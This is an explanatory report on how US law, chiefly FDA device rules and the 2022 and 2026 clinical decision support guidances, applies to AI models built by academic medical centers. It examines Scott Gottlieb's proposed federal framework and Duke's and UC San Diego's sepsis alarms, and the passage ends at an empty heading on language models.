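# Scott Gottlieb's proposal for a federal framework for AI models built in academic medical centers

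## How US law treats clinical AI, and where hospital-built models fall

The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wants Congress to write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use. The rules would regulate these models without treating them as commercial medical devices.

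An academic medical center is a hospital or hospital system joined to a medical school. It treats patients, teaches and does research. Many of these centers build their own clinical AI models, which are software that learns from data and informs how clinicians diagnose, treat or monitor patients. A common kind uses a patient's electronic health record, which contains their tests, notes and prescriptions, to estimate how likely the patient is to get worse. A model is hospital-built if the hospital developed it for its own patients, and commercial if a company sells or licenses it to hospitals. Both kinds may use the same data and produce the same estimate, but it is hard to say whether the same law covers both.

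### When software is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, and it does not work mainly by chemical action in the body, as a drug does. Software alone can meet this definition. In a webinar presenting the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the agency's Sonja Fulmer gave the example of a program that examines a smartphone photo of a mole to tell whether it is benign or malignant. In 2016, Congress excluded hospital administration programs, general wellness apps and patient record systems from the definition.

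People in the industry disagree about where the FDA's authority ends. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, described manufacturers who avoid explicit medical claims, or present a product as a wellness tool, to avoid FDA oversight.

Most devices that carry real risk need premarket review, meaning the FDA examines them before their makers may market them. One of the three main routes is a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the Act, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Aidoc did this in 2018 with BriefCase, which flags suspected brain bleeds on CT scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. Aidoc compared it to ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist.

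ContaCT had no forerunner, so Viz.ai used De Novo review, the route for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k). Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, normally from clinical trials. R2 Technology used this route in 1998 for ImageChecker, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, though the FDA moved that type of software to a lower risk class in 2020.

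The FDA had authorized more than 950 AI devices by late 2024, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. The count had passed 1,500 by August 2026, according to Pearl's *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (2026). Most came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which the Bipartisan Policy Center says often requires no clinical trial.

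All three routes suit a product that stays the same after review, but clinical AI often doesn't. A model's accuracy can change, or drift, as patients, medical practice or record-keeping change. A model that does well in one hospital can also do badly in the next, which hospitals can check through local validation, testing the model on their own patients. The FDA lets companies file a predetermined change control plan, a list of future updates that the agency approves in advance, but the Bipartisan Policy Center still saw limited room to update a model without a new submission. The agency also reviews products rather than how hospitals use them. "We need to focus on the bedside," the Penn pathologist Daniel Herman told Penn LDI, adding that the FDA does not oversee that space.

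### The decision support exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress also removed some software that advises clinicians from the device category. To qualify for this decision support exemption, software has to meet four conditions, all of them. The FDA sets them out in its current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. Inputs: its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
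2. Information: its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as studies and treatment guidelines.
3. Recommendation: its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Independent review: it lets the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

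Congress did not specify what makes a series of readings a "pattern" or when a recommendation becomes an instruction. In practice, the exemption's scope has roughly matched the FDA's interpretation of it, which the agency has changed twice.

In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA proposed enforcement discretion for some advisory software that still counted as a device, meaning the agency would choose not to apply rules it said it had the power to apply. The draft drew 67 sets of comments, some asking for a broader policy and others for a narrower one. In September 2022 the FDA published the final version without the policy or the international risk scale on which it had based the draft. The law firm Akin Gump judged in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* that the FDA had significantly narrowed the exemption.

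The FDA did most of the narrowing through the recommendation condition. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), it said that software giving a risk score or probability for a specific disease provides a specific output, not a recommendation. It treated time-critical alarms the same way. The agency was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer when they see only one than when they see a list, and that urgency makes this worse. Software could therefore meet the condition by offering a ranked list of treatments, but not by offering only one.

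At the FDA webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked about risk scores that rest on clinical consensus, such as the Wells score for a blood clot in the lung. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA answered that under a separate guidance the agency already exercised enforcement discretion for simple calculations in routine clinical use. A familiar score could therefore go into software without review, while a machine-learned score for the same disease was a device that needed it. The FDA denied that complexity itself was the obstacle. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of its digital health center, stressed that even deep neural networks could meet the four conditions. Gottlieb was unpersuaded, and argued in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that the FDA's approach could keep advanced tools out of record systems. The chairman of the Senate's health committee also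 criticized the approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. It did not ask for public comment first. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called that unusual for changes of this size. The new guidance omits the sentence about risk scores. Software that offers a single recommendation still fails the recommendation condition, but the agency now says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

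Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test gets enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant is fine, but predicting death in the hospital from near real-time readings, so that staff can intervene immediately, remains subject to oversight. In at least one case the agency largely reversed itself. In 2022 it said that software that picked out a specific chemotherapy drug based on the diagnosis and a confirmed biopsy was a device. Now, software that uses the same facts to tell a doctor that a patient falls within a drug's approved population can be outside the device category.

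It is unclear how far anyone can rely on this policy, because a later FDA could reverse it without going to Congress. Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, although *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, described it as exempt from the definition. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) also notes that the policy may not last, and adds that the agency never explained how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The FDA is still making policy in this area, and in August 2026 it asked for comment on a discussion paper about generative AI (Reuter, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, 2026).

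### A sepsis score under both guidances

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill quickly, so hospitals want early warning. Suppose a model reads a patient's age, temperature, blood pressure, white-cell count and blood lactate from the medical record, estimates the chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and pages a nurse when that chance passes a threshold.

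Whether a model's inputs make it a device depends on how often the readings arrive. Laboratory results and a blood pressure taken on admission are acceptable inputs under either guidance. Repeated measurements count as a pattern, but the FDA gives no exact frequency at which single readings become one. In 2026 it added that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't count as a pattern. This helps a model that runs once, at admission, but does little for one that refreshes every hour, because the FDA's examples of devices still include software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration.

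The information condition is easier to meet. In 2022 the FDA wanted the kind of information that clinicians normally exchange in conversation. O'Leary's rule of thumb at the FDA webinar was whether one doctor would mention it to another in the hallway. A doctor might well mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but would not go through hundreds of readings. Lactate and white-cell counts meet the condition, but a model drawing on several hundred obscure fields of the record might not have met it in 2022. Such a model has a better chance under the 2026 version, because information no longer has to be something clinicians would discuss if accepted medical sources support its relevance.

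Under the 2022 guidance, the score clearly fails the recommendation condition, both because it is a probability and because it is an urgent alarm. The FDA's one-page summary, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, listed risk scores, probabilities and time-critical outputs as signs of a device, and TechTarget reported at the time that sepsis prediction was among the tools the FDA had named. In 2026 the FDA stopped counting time pressure under this condition, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). But their slides still show a sepsis alarm failing the condition because it is a specific diagnostic output or directive.

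The sepsis alarm fails the independent review condition under both guidances, because a nurse answering an urgent page has no time to work through the basis for the number. Enforcement discretion covers only software that meets all the other conditions, so the alarm doesn't qualify for that either. It was therefore a device in 2022 and still is. Device status does not make the alarm illegal, and AI sepsis products can be authorized. The company Prenosis obtained De Novo authorization for an AI sepsis test in April 2024.

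Suppose instead that the model used the same inputs to estimate the risk of sepsis over the three months after discharge, for a doctor to consider at a follow-up visit. In 2022 the risk score alone would have made it a device. In 2026 the FDA would probably not regulate it, judging by the heart-disease example.

Developers noticed this incentive early. Mark Sendak of Duke asked at the FDA webinar whether a developer could lengthen a model's prediction window until the clinician had time to read the relevant literature. O'Leary said there was no single cutoff, and advised keeping the output a recommendation rather than an alarm. In its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, the Reason Foundation complains that developers now remove urgent alerts and specific probabilities to avoid device status, which leaves clinicians with weaker tools. The foundation campaigns for less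 regulation, so it has a reason to make this complaint, but Sendak's question suggests that developers do feel this pressure.

### The disputed status of hospital-built models

So far everything has depended on what the software does. Hospitals that write their own tend to argue from who they are.

Gary Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI that many academic centers are building AI systems and that most of them consider these systems exempt from FDA oversight. They reason that the FDA has authority only over firms that market across state lines. Weissman is well placed to know what his peers believe, but he was not reporting survey results, and his account does not show that their interpretation is correct.

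The Act's text gives this position some support. The duty to file a 510(k) falls on someone who must register with the FDA and is about to introduce a device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution". A hospital that never offers its model to anyone else can fairly say that it distributes nothing. But the argument is weaker than it sounds. The definition of a device does not mention sales or state lines, and when the government goes to court over a device, the Act requires judges to presume a connection with interstate commerce. Courts have also sometimes accepted a slight connection. In *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's authority over a Colorado clinic that processed patients' stem cells and injected them back into the same patients. The clinic had mixed in an antibiotic from out of state, which the court found to be a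 sufficient connection. The product was a drug, not software, so the case is only an analogy, but a court could reason similarly about a hospital whose model runs on servers bought from another state.

The clinic also argued, unsuccessfully, that it was practicing medicine, which is for the states to regulate. Hospitals can make the same argument about AI. O'Leary did say at the FDA webinar that the agency "does not regulate the practice of medicine", but he was answering a question about how clinicians get training. The section of the Act that protects medical judgment covers a practitioner's freedom to prescribe or administer a "legally marketed" device. It protects a doctor who uses an authorized device for an unauthorized purpose, but it does not seem to help a hospital whose device has never been through review.

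A better argument comes from the registration rules. Under 21 CFR 807.65(d), licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register with the FDA. They are also exempt from the 510(k) requirement, which applies to those who must register. The exemption easily covers a cardiologist who codes a risk calculator for her own clinic. It is harder to apply to a health system, because the system holds no license to practice as a physician does, its data scientists usually aren't practitioners, and thousands of clinicians may see the model's output. The exemption removes certain duties from the maker, but the software is still a device, and its exempt status is not evidence that it works well.

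FDA staff came close to addressing this question at the agency's 2022 webinar. Senan Ebrahim of Harvard asked about a risk score that he might define himself, perhaps with a machine learning model he had built, for a non-urgent decision. O'Leary suggested that, before considering the decision support exemption, he look at the agency's guidance on mobile medical apps, which covers a clinician who offers something for use in an individual practice or a practice group. He then said that the question raised "challenging issues" and referred Ebrahim to an FDA email address. He did not say whether a hospital with several thousand staff can count as a practice group.

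The FDA has treated hospitals as manufacturers in other areas. In 2000 it did so for hospitals that reprocess single-use devices, such as catheters, for use on another patient. In a 2011 rule it did the same for hospitals that build their own software to move and store data from medical devices, though Congress removed most of that software from the device category in 2016. Neither precedent concerns AI, but together they make it hard to argue that a hospital cannot be a device maker.

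A hospital-built sepsis alarm is therefore most likely a medical device under US law. The hospital can reasonably argue that it need not file a 510(k), but its argument that the FDA has no authority over the model at all is weak. The 2026 guidance does not resolve this, because in it the FDA classifies software by function and makes no separate provision for software that a hospital writes. The FDA and laboratories had a very similar dispute over laboratory-developed tests, the diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses.

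Academic centers do not necessarily benefit from the regulatory confusion. UC San Diego complained in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than vendors of medical record software, even when they all deploy equivalent models. It also conceded that health systems lack the expertise and resources to keep AI-related harm from reaching patients, which weakens the case for letting hospitals regulate themselves.

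### Rules that apply whoever built the model

Hospitals must follow other rules whether or not a model counts as a medical device. These rules mostly concern consent, data and fairness, so a model could satisfy all of them and still be wrong about half its patients. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* lists two federal bodies working on AI besides the FDA: the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces privacy and anti-discrimination law in health care, and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

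The earliest check is research ethics review. Federally funded research on human subjects generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. But when a hospital introduces a model as routine care or quality improvement, it often doesn't classify this as research, so a board may never review it. Device status matters here too, because the FDA has its own rules for clinical studies of devices. When a participant in the FDA webinar asked whether those rules apply to studies of exempt software, the officials said the question was beyond the scope of the session.

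Privacy law restrains hospital-built models less than one might expect. The federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, let a hospital use patient records without asking each patient if the use is for treatment or for the hospital's own operations, including improving the quality of care. Using them for research requires either the patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board.

The anti-discrimination rule is newer and applies more directly to AI. Since May 2025, a regulation implementing section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule covers tools a hospital builds as well as those it buys.

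Transparency rules for record software, by contrast, apply to vendors. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for their record systems have had to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including how they developed and tested it. A hospital that builds its own model doesn't have to disclose this information. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, so it has the least certain future of these federal rules.

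Clinical AI is also subject to state law. Congress tried to override state AI laws twice, once with a ten-year moratorium and once through a defense bill, but dropped both provisions before passing the bills (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*). The AAMC, the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, told the health department in February 2026 that differences between state rules were among the barriers to using AI in care, along with worries about liability and privacy.

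## Gottlieb's proposal and the experts' support for it

A hospital that builds its own sepsis alarm today has most likely built a medical device, but it has a reasonable excuse for never submitting it to the FDA. Gottlieb wants Congress to replace this arrangement. In an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, which RAPS covered in October 2026, he rejects the two simplest alternatives, which are to treat hospital-built models as commercial devices or to leave them unregulated. The first would subject them to the same kind of review as Viz.ai's stroke software. The second would confirm what Weissman says most academic centers already believe, that their own systems are not regulated.

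RAPS's summary of the piece states this position but gives no provisions, so quite different laws would fit it. Models that the FDA does not regulate "as commercial medical devices" might still be devices, with lighter duties for makers who don't sell them, and the FDA would keep its power to order a recall. Or Congress could take the models out of the device category, as it did with patient record systems in 2016, and put another body in charge. Hospitals might barely notice the difference day to day, but it would matter a great deal after a model had harmed someone.

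Three experts told RAPS's news service that they support the plan. The summary does not name them or give their reasons, and their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because reporters don't try to interview a representative sample. Even if the three had been picked at random, they would all be in favor one time in eight if experts were evenly split. Supporters may also want different things from the plan. One might like it because it spares hospitals FDA review, and another because it would require outside checks on hospitals' models, which often get none now.

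Other experts have called for more FDA oversight. Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025), a RAPS news report, includes a response to an earlier Gottlieb article on record software from Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who directs a program on drug regulation and law at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Kesselheim wanted the FDA to oversee "all AI-enabled tools used in health care delivery", with as few exemptions as possible, because so little is known about how AI affects medical decisions. His words also cover hospital-built models. He said the industry should welcome this oversight, since doctors and patients would trust products whose data the FDA had reviewed. A report in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) also recommended expanding the FDA's role, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*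 (2025).

### How Gottlieb's position developed

Since 2023 Gottlieb has fairly consistently wanted AI to reach doctors without the full burden of device regulation, though his views on who should make this happen have varied more.

Gottlieb first looked to the FDA. In *Regulators face novel challenges as artificial intelligence tools enter medical practice*, he suggested that regulators could approve AI tools for narrow uses, with labels explaining their limits, and allow for clinicians applying their own judgment to the output. His *Strategies for Regulating Disruptive Medical Technologies* (2023) dealt with devices built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He drew lessons from how the FDA had handled other new technologies, the first of which was to start with established processes.

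By July 2024 Gottlieb was asking for a new law. In a LinkedIn post, whose text also appears as OncoDaily's *Congress must adopt a more modern policy scheme for advancing medical AI*, he complained that the FDA was "forced to apply an outdated regulatory model" to AI. He proposed borrowing from the VALID Act, a failed bill on diagnostic tests. In February 2025 he again focused on the FDA, in the article on the website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Washington think tank where he works.

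### The 2025 argument and its critics

In his 2025 article, Gottlieb writes that he thinks AI would be most useful inside the electronic health record, where a program could combine test results, scans and specialists' notes and spot things a clinician might miss. He argues that Congress meant in 2016 to exempt such software as long as it advised clinicians and left the decision to them. FDA policy followed that intention while he was commissioner, from 2017 to 2019.

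Gottlieb believed the FDA's 2022 guidance departed from it. He objected to how the guidance treated urgency and automation bias. He also read the guidance as classifying any program that combined data from several sources as a device if the clinician couldn't tell how the program had reached its conclusion. He feared that almost any AI feature inside a record system might therefore count as a device, and might even make the entire record system one.

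Gottlieb says that many health-record companies had already left out analytical features to avoid FDA review, though he gives no figures. For a while, the workaround was for another company to build the feature as a separate device, which hospitals would buy as an add-on. This was manageable for programs that only analyzed scans or laboratory results, but he argues that it works badly for programs whose value depends on using the whole medical record.

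In 2025, Gottlieb proposed that companies selling record systems be spared premarket review for AI tools that give clinicians more information but do not diagnose or choose treatment by themselves. The companies would have to meet FDA criteria for designing and validating the tools, and the FDA would then use evidence from hospitals to verify that the tools improved decisions. That proposal was already a middle way between device review and no regulation, but it did not address academic medical centers, which are the subject of his 2026 proposal.

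Parts of the argument are weak. The 21st Century Cures Act already addresses the worry about entire record systems by barring the FDA from regulating a product's exempt functions as devices merely because another function is one. Congress, not the FDA, also wrote two of the limits Gottlieb dislikes, the exemption's conditions on medical images and independent review. He says the law was meant to focus on how software presents its analysis, not on how clinicians use it, but the independent review condition concerns both. If he wants programs that read scans or whose reasoning is opaque to skip FDA review, Congress will have to change the 2016 law, because returning to its intent won't be enough.

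The article's main piece of evidence is also ambiguous. Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better about cases than the participating physicians did, yet giving physicians the chatbot did not significantly improve their decisions. He blames this partly on their having to open a separate portal. He may be right, but the study didn't test a built-in tool, so it can't show that one would have done better. The result is some evidence against the FDA's fear of automation bias, because physicians who simply deferred to the chatbot should have scored about as well as it did. But building the tool into the record is supposed to make physicians use it more, so it could also make them defer to it more.

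Gottlieb objects to regulating a tool merely because it is so capable that clinicians will probably accept its analysis in full. The FDA treats that acceptance as a hazard. Who is right depends on how accurate the tool is in the hospital that uses it. Clinicians' deference helps patients if the tool is accurate, but otherwise it spreads the tool's errors to every patient it scores. A rule that decides only whether software is a device can't resolve this, because that requires testing the model on that hospital's patients.

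Gottlieb's reliance on the clinician's judgment also fits poorly with his own predictions. In an article on the website of his speakers' bureau, WWSG, he wrote that AI tools will "in many cases, begin to substitute" for the people who provide care, which he thought could help with the rising cost of medical labor. If he is right about substitution, a rule that exempts tools from review because a clinician makes the decision will suit fewer and fewer of them.

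### Why he may now prefer Congress

The FDA has since moved somewhat closer to Gottlieb's position. MedTech Dive reported in February 2025 that experts thought the new Trump administration could roll back the 2022 guidance, and the agency replaced it in January 2026. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, also promised a "new regulatory framework for AI". RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, published in June 2026 after Makary had resigned, called the January changes useful but modest and the promises more important.

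That same month, Gottlieb wrote in *Making the FDA Great Again* that thousands of FDA employees had been fired or had left under pressure in a year of confusion, and that the agency's cancer center had lost about half of its roughly 100 clinical reviewers since January 2025. He praised the agency's past practice of making policy through drafts and public comment so that it would survive a change of president. The January guidance on decision support had skipped the comment stage. Gottlieb also argued that elected officials should influence how flexible the FDA is about new technologies such as AI.

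All this would be a good reason to want a statute, although Gottlieb did not mention hospital-built models there and may have had other reasons. The staff losses are also a problem for his proposal, because the FDA would need people who understand clinical AI to enforce any new rules Congress gave it.

### Gottlieb's affiliations

Gottlieb has financial and institutional interests in this area. His speaker biography for an April 2026 conference, Joint Meeting's *Scott Gotlieb* [sic], lists him as a partner at New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, and as a board member of Pfizer, UnitedHealth Group, the gene-sequencing company Illumina and Tempus AI, which sells AI tools and genetic tests for choosing treatments. He also serves on the executive committee of the Mount Sinai Health System's board. Mount Sinai is an academic medical center, so Gottlieb helps govern one of the institutions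 his proposal would cover.

In his June article, Gottlieb disclosed payments for serving on the boards of those four companies and of Xaira Therapeutics, which uses AI to discover drugs. He did not mention New Enterprise Associates or Mount Sinai in the disclosure.

It isn't obvious whether these interests favor lighter rules. Lighter rules would help Mount Sinai if it builds its own models. They could hurt a company like Tempus AI, whose products would still need FDA review while a hospital's rival model would not. But a venture investor might profit if academic centers could develop models cheaply under the lighter rules and then spin them off into companies. These interests don't make Gottlieb's argument wrong, but they make it important to know what his plan would allow once a model leaves the hospital that built it.

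### Seven questions for any statute

Whatever Gottlieb's own text provides, Congress would have to answer at least seven questions to turn the idea into law:

1. Which institutions qualify?
2. Which models do the rules cover?
3. What evidence must a center have before it uses a model on patients?
4. Who checks that evidence?
5. What must the center monitor and report afterwards?
6. What happens when a center shares or sells a model, or builds one on a company's model?
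7. Who is liable when a model harms a patient?

According to RAPS's summary, the plan covers only models "developed and used in academic medical centers". This partly answers questions 1 and 2, but the summary does not answer the other five.

Even academic medical centers are hard to define. Federal law defines them in the rules that stop doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest. The definition requires a medical school or a hospital with several training programs, a faculty practice, and an affiliated hospital where faculty members make up most of the medical staff and admit most of the patients. Congress could borrow this definition, but it is based on teaching, not on whether a hospital can build or test software. AAMC membership would also be a crude test, because the members include Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which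 the federal government runs itself.

A test of competence would make more sense than a test of academic status. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review of AI in hospitals, found that the ability to oversee AI is concentrated in a few well-resourced institutions. The academic label may not reliably identify them. If Congress uses it as a shortcut, it could admit teaching hospitals without a data science team and exclude capable systems that have no medical school.

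Whether the law would tighten or loosen regulation depends on which models it covers. Special rules would probably reduce the legal burden on the six-hour sepsis alarm, which is already a device, but they would add to the burden on the three-month sepsis score, which the FDA would probably not regulate. A statute that covered only devices would mostly be deregulation, while one that covered every clinical AI model could regulate many programs that now get no outside review. The phrase "developed and used" also leaves it unclear whether one center may use a model that another center developed.

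A center can gather evidence about a model in several ways. It can run the model on old records and see whether it would have predicted what happened. It can run the model on current patients without showing anyone the output, which reveals problems such as test results that arrive too late to be useful. Or it can run a trial to find out whether patients do better when staff see the score. Each step costs more than the last and shows more. A sepsis alarm could pass the first two and still not help patients, if nurses ignore it or would have noticed the same patients anyway. In 2025 Gottlieb wanted criteria for design and validation but did not say which of these tests they should require.

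Several candidates already exist for checking hospital AI models. Penn researchers Weissman and Herman point to the law on clinical laboratories, which increases scrutiny with the complexity of a test and the risk to patients. A laboratory director is personally accountable for the work. According to Penn LDI, the researchers think a similar arrangement could make hospital AI safer without holding back innovation. The weakness is that the director would work for the institution that built the model and wants to use it.

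Bergman, also writing in Penn LDI, proposes a more centralized plan. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Accreditors and medical specialty boards would help set the benchmarks, and developers would fund the office through fees. Models would get an independent examiner, but a hospital that doesn't share its model would have no sales from which to recover the fee, as a company could.

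A third idea comes from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who want generative AI tools to go through supervised practice and regular assessment, as human clinicians do (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Academic medical centers are a natural place for supervised practice. Google develops such tools, so Patel's employer has a stake in the outcome.

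Monitoring is difficult because a useful model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose the sepsis alarm goes off, a nurse responds, and the patient gets antibiotics early and never develops sepsis. In the records, this looks the same as a false alarm. A center that only compares predictions with outcomes may conclude that its model is getting worse when it is working. The statute would have to require a better check, such as expert review of a sample of cases, and specify what result obliges a center to switch the model off.

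The framework would also have to specify who must be told when a model fails. Under current FDA rules, hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. A center that builds its own alarm is arguably both a hospital and a manufacturer. If Congress took hospital-built models out of the device category without writing new reporting rules, both duties would disappear for those models.

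The question about sharing and selling may matter most in practice, because fewer models are now clearly either hospital-built or commercial. Athni reports in *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI* that academic centers are increasingly developing AI with technology companies instead of just buying it. If a center adapts a company's language model to its own records, the result could count as hospital-built, even though the center can't inspect most of what it is running and the company may later change the underlying model. If jointly developed models qualify for lighter rules, a company has a reason to find an academic partner and launch its product there first.

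An alarm that a center gives to a rural hospital for free isn't commercial in the usual sense, but it poses much the same risk to patients as one sold by a company. The rural hospital has different patients from the center's and probably nobody who can test the model on them.

Groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). That argument could be used against academic centers, because a hospital that builds a model is its maker. The American Medical Association instead gives physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for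 clinical AI*, 2026). In an academic center, the developer and the organization are the same, and the organization often employs the physician too.

A federal statute could also change which claims injured patients can bring under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device's maker from many state lawsuits over its safety. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) process generally don't get this protection. A hospital-built model under special rules would fit neither category, so Congress would need to decide whether a center that follows the rules is immune from such claims or has a better defense in court.

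## Clinical AI that academic medical centers have built

The six-hour sepsis alarm discussed above is hypothetical, but Duke and UC San Diego have each built one much like it. NYU Langone and Stanford have built tools that use language models to read patients' records. All four systems have run on live patient data, though the evidence for them varies a lot.

### Sepsis alarms at Duke and UC San Diego

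Duke launched Sepsis Watch, its sepsis alarm, in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in November 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe the model in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. It takes in a patient's demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, and every hour it produces a risk of sepsis between 0 and 1. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

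Earlier automated alerts at Duke had worn out the staff without improving outcomes, so the team sent the results to one nurse on the hospital's rapid response team. The nurse watches a tablet and phones the emergency physician about every patient who has sepsis or is at high risk of it. The physician must confirm the diagnosis before the patient moves to the treatment list.

The team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device. That classification would be hard to defend under the FDA's later guidance. Duke's clinical leaders had also chosen accuracy over reasoning that staff could follow, which makes it difficult for clinicians to review the basis for an alert.

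Duke researchers trained and first validated the model on 42,979 hospital encounters, then tested it on 39,786 later ones, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The model ran silently on live data for three months before launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay. The team set the alert threshold so that one nurse would get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour.

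Duke then ran a weaker trial, which compared patients before and after the launch at one hospital. It had considered randomizing, but worried that the small group of trained nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison patients. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. The main outcome was how often patients received the sepsis "bundle", a set of tests and treatments that Medicare expects within hours. Before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got the three-hour bundle items Duke tracked, and 8.9% died in the hospital.

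It is much less clear whether those numbers improved. As of January 2024, Duke had reported no patient outcomes, according to the UC San Diego team, which was building a competing model. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits Sepsis Watch with better bundle compliance, but the percentages it cites are Duke's figures from before the launch.

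UC San Diego has published stronger evidence for its own sepsis alarm, COMPOSER. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model using data on 515,720 patients from two health systems. COMPOSER reads the medical record in real time. To reduce false alarms, it labels a case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction when the patient differs too much from those it was trained on. Alerts go to the patient's nurse, who decides whether to involve a physician. In the first five months, each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month on average, and nurses responded to over half of the alerts by notifying a physician immediately.

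*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the alarm's launch with 1,152 from after it, at two emergency departments. It used the earlier data to forecast that 11.4% of the later patients would have died in the hospital without the alarm. The actual figure was 9.5%, which is 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. Bundle compliance was 53%, against a forecast of 48%.

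Much of the mortality result depends on the forecast. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points, and the rest of the effect comes from the forecast that it would otherwise have risen. That forecast is plausible, since the alarm's first five months ran from December to April and the researchers adjusted for season and for how sick patients were. But both emergency departments had the alarm, so there was no comparison group from the same months to test the forecast. A launch also draws attention to sepsis, which could improve care for a while even if the model didn't help.

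The team reported several other limits. The drop in deaths was statistically significant at the hospital that serves many poorer patients, but not at the one that takes the most complex cases. The team did not measure how the alarm affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would call a doctor, which is a reasonable explanation for fewer deaths, but nurses probably call about the patients who most obviously need treatment.

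COMPOSER has stayed in use, at least for research. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a 2025 multicenter study, used COMPOSER's score to sort patients into "possible" and "probable" sepsis.

### Language models at NYU Langone and Stanford

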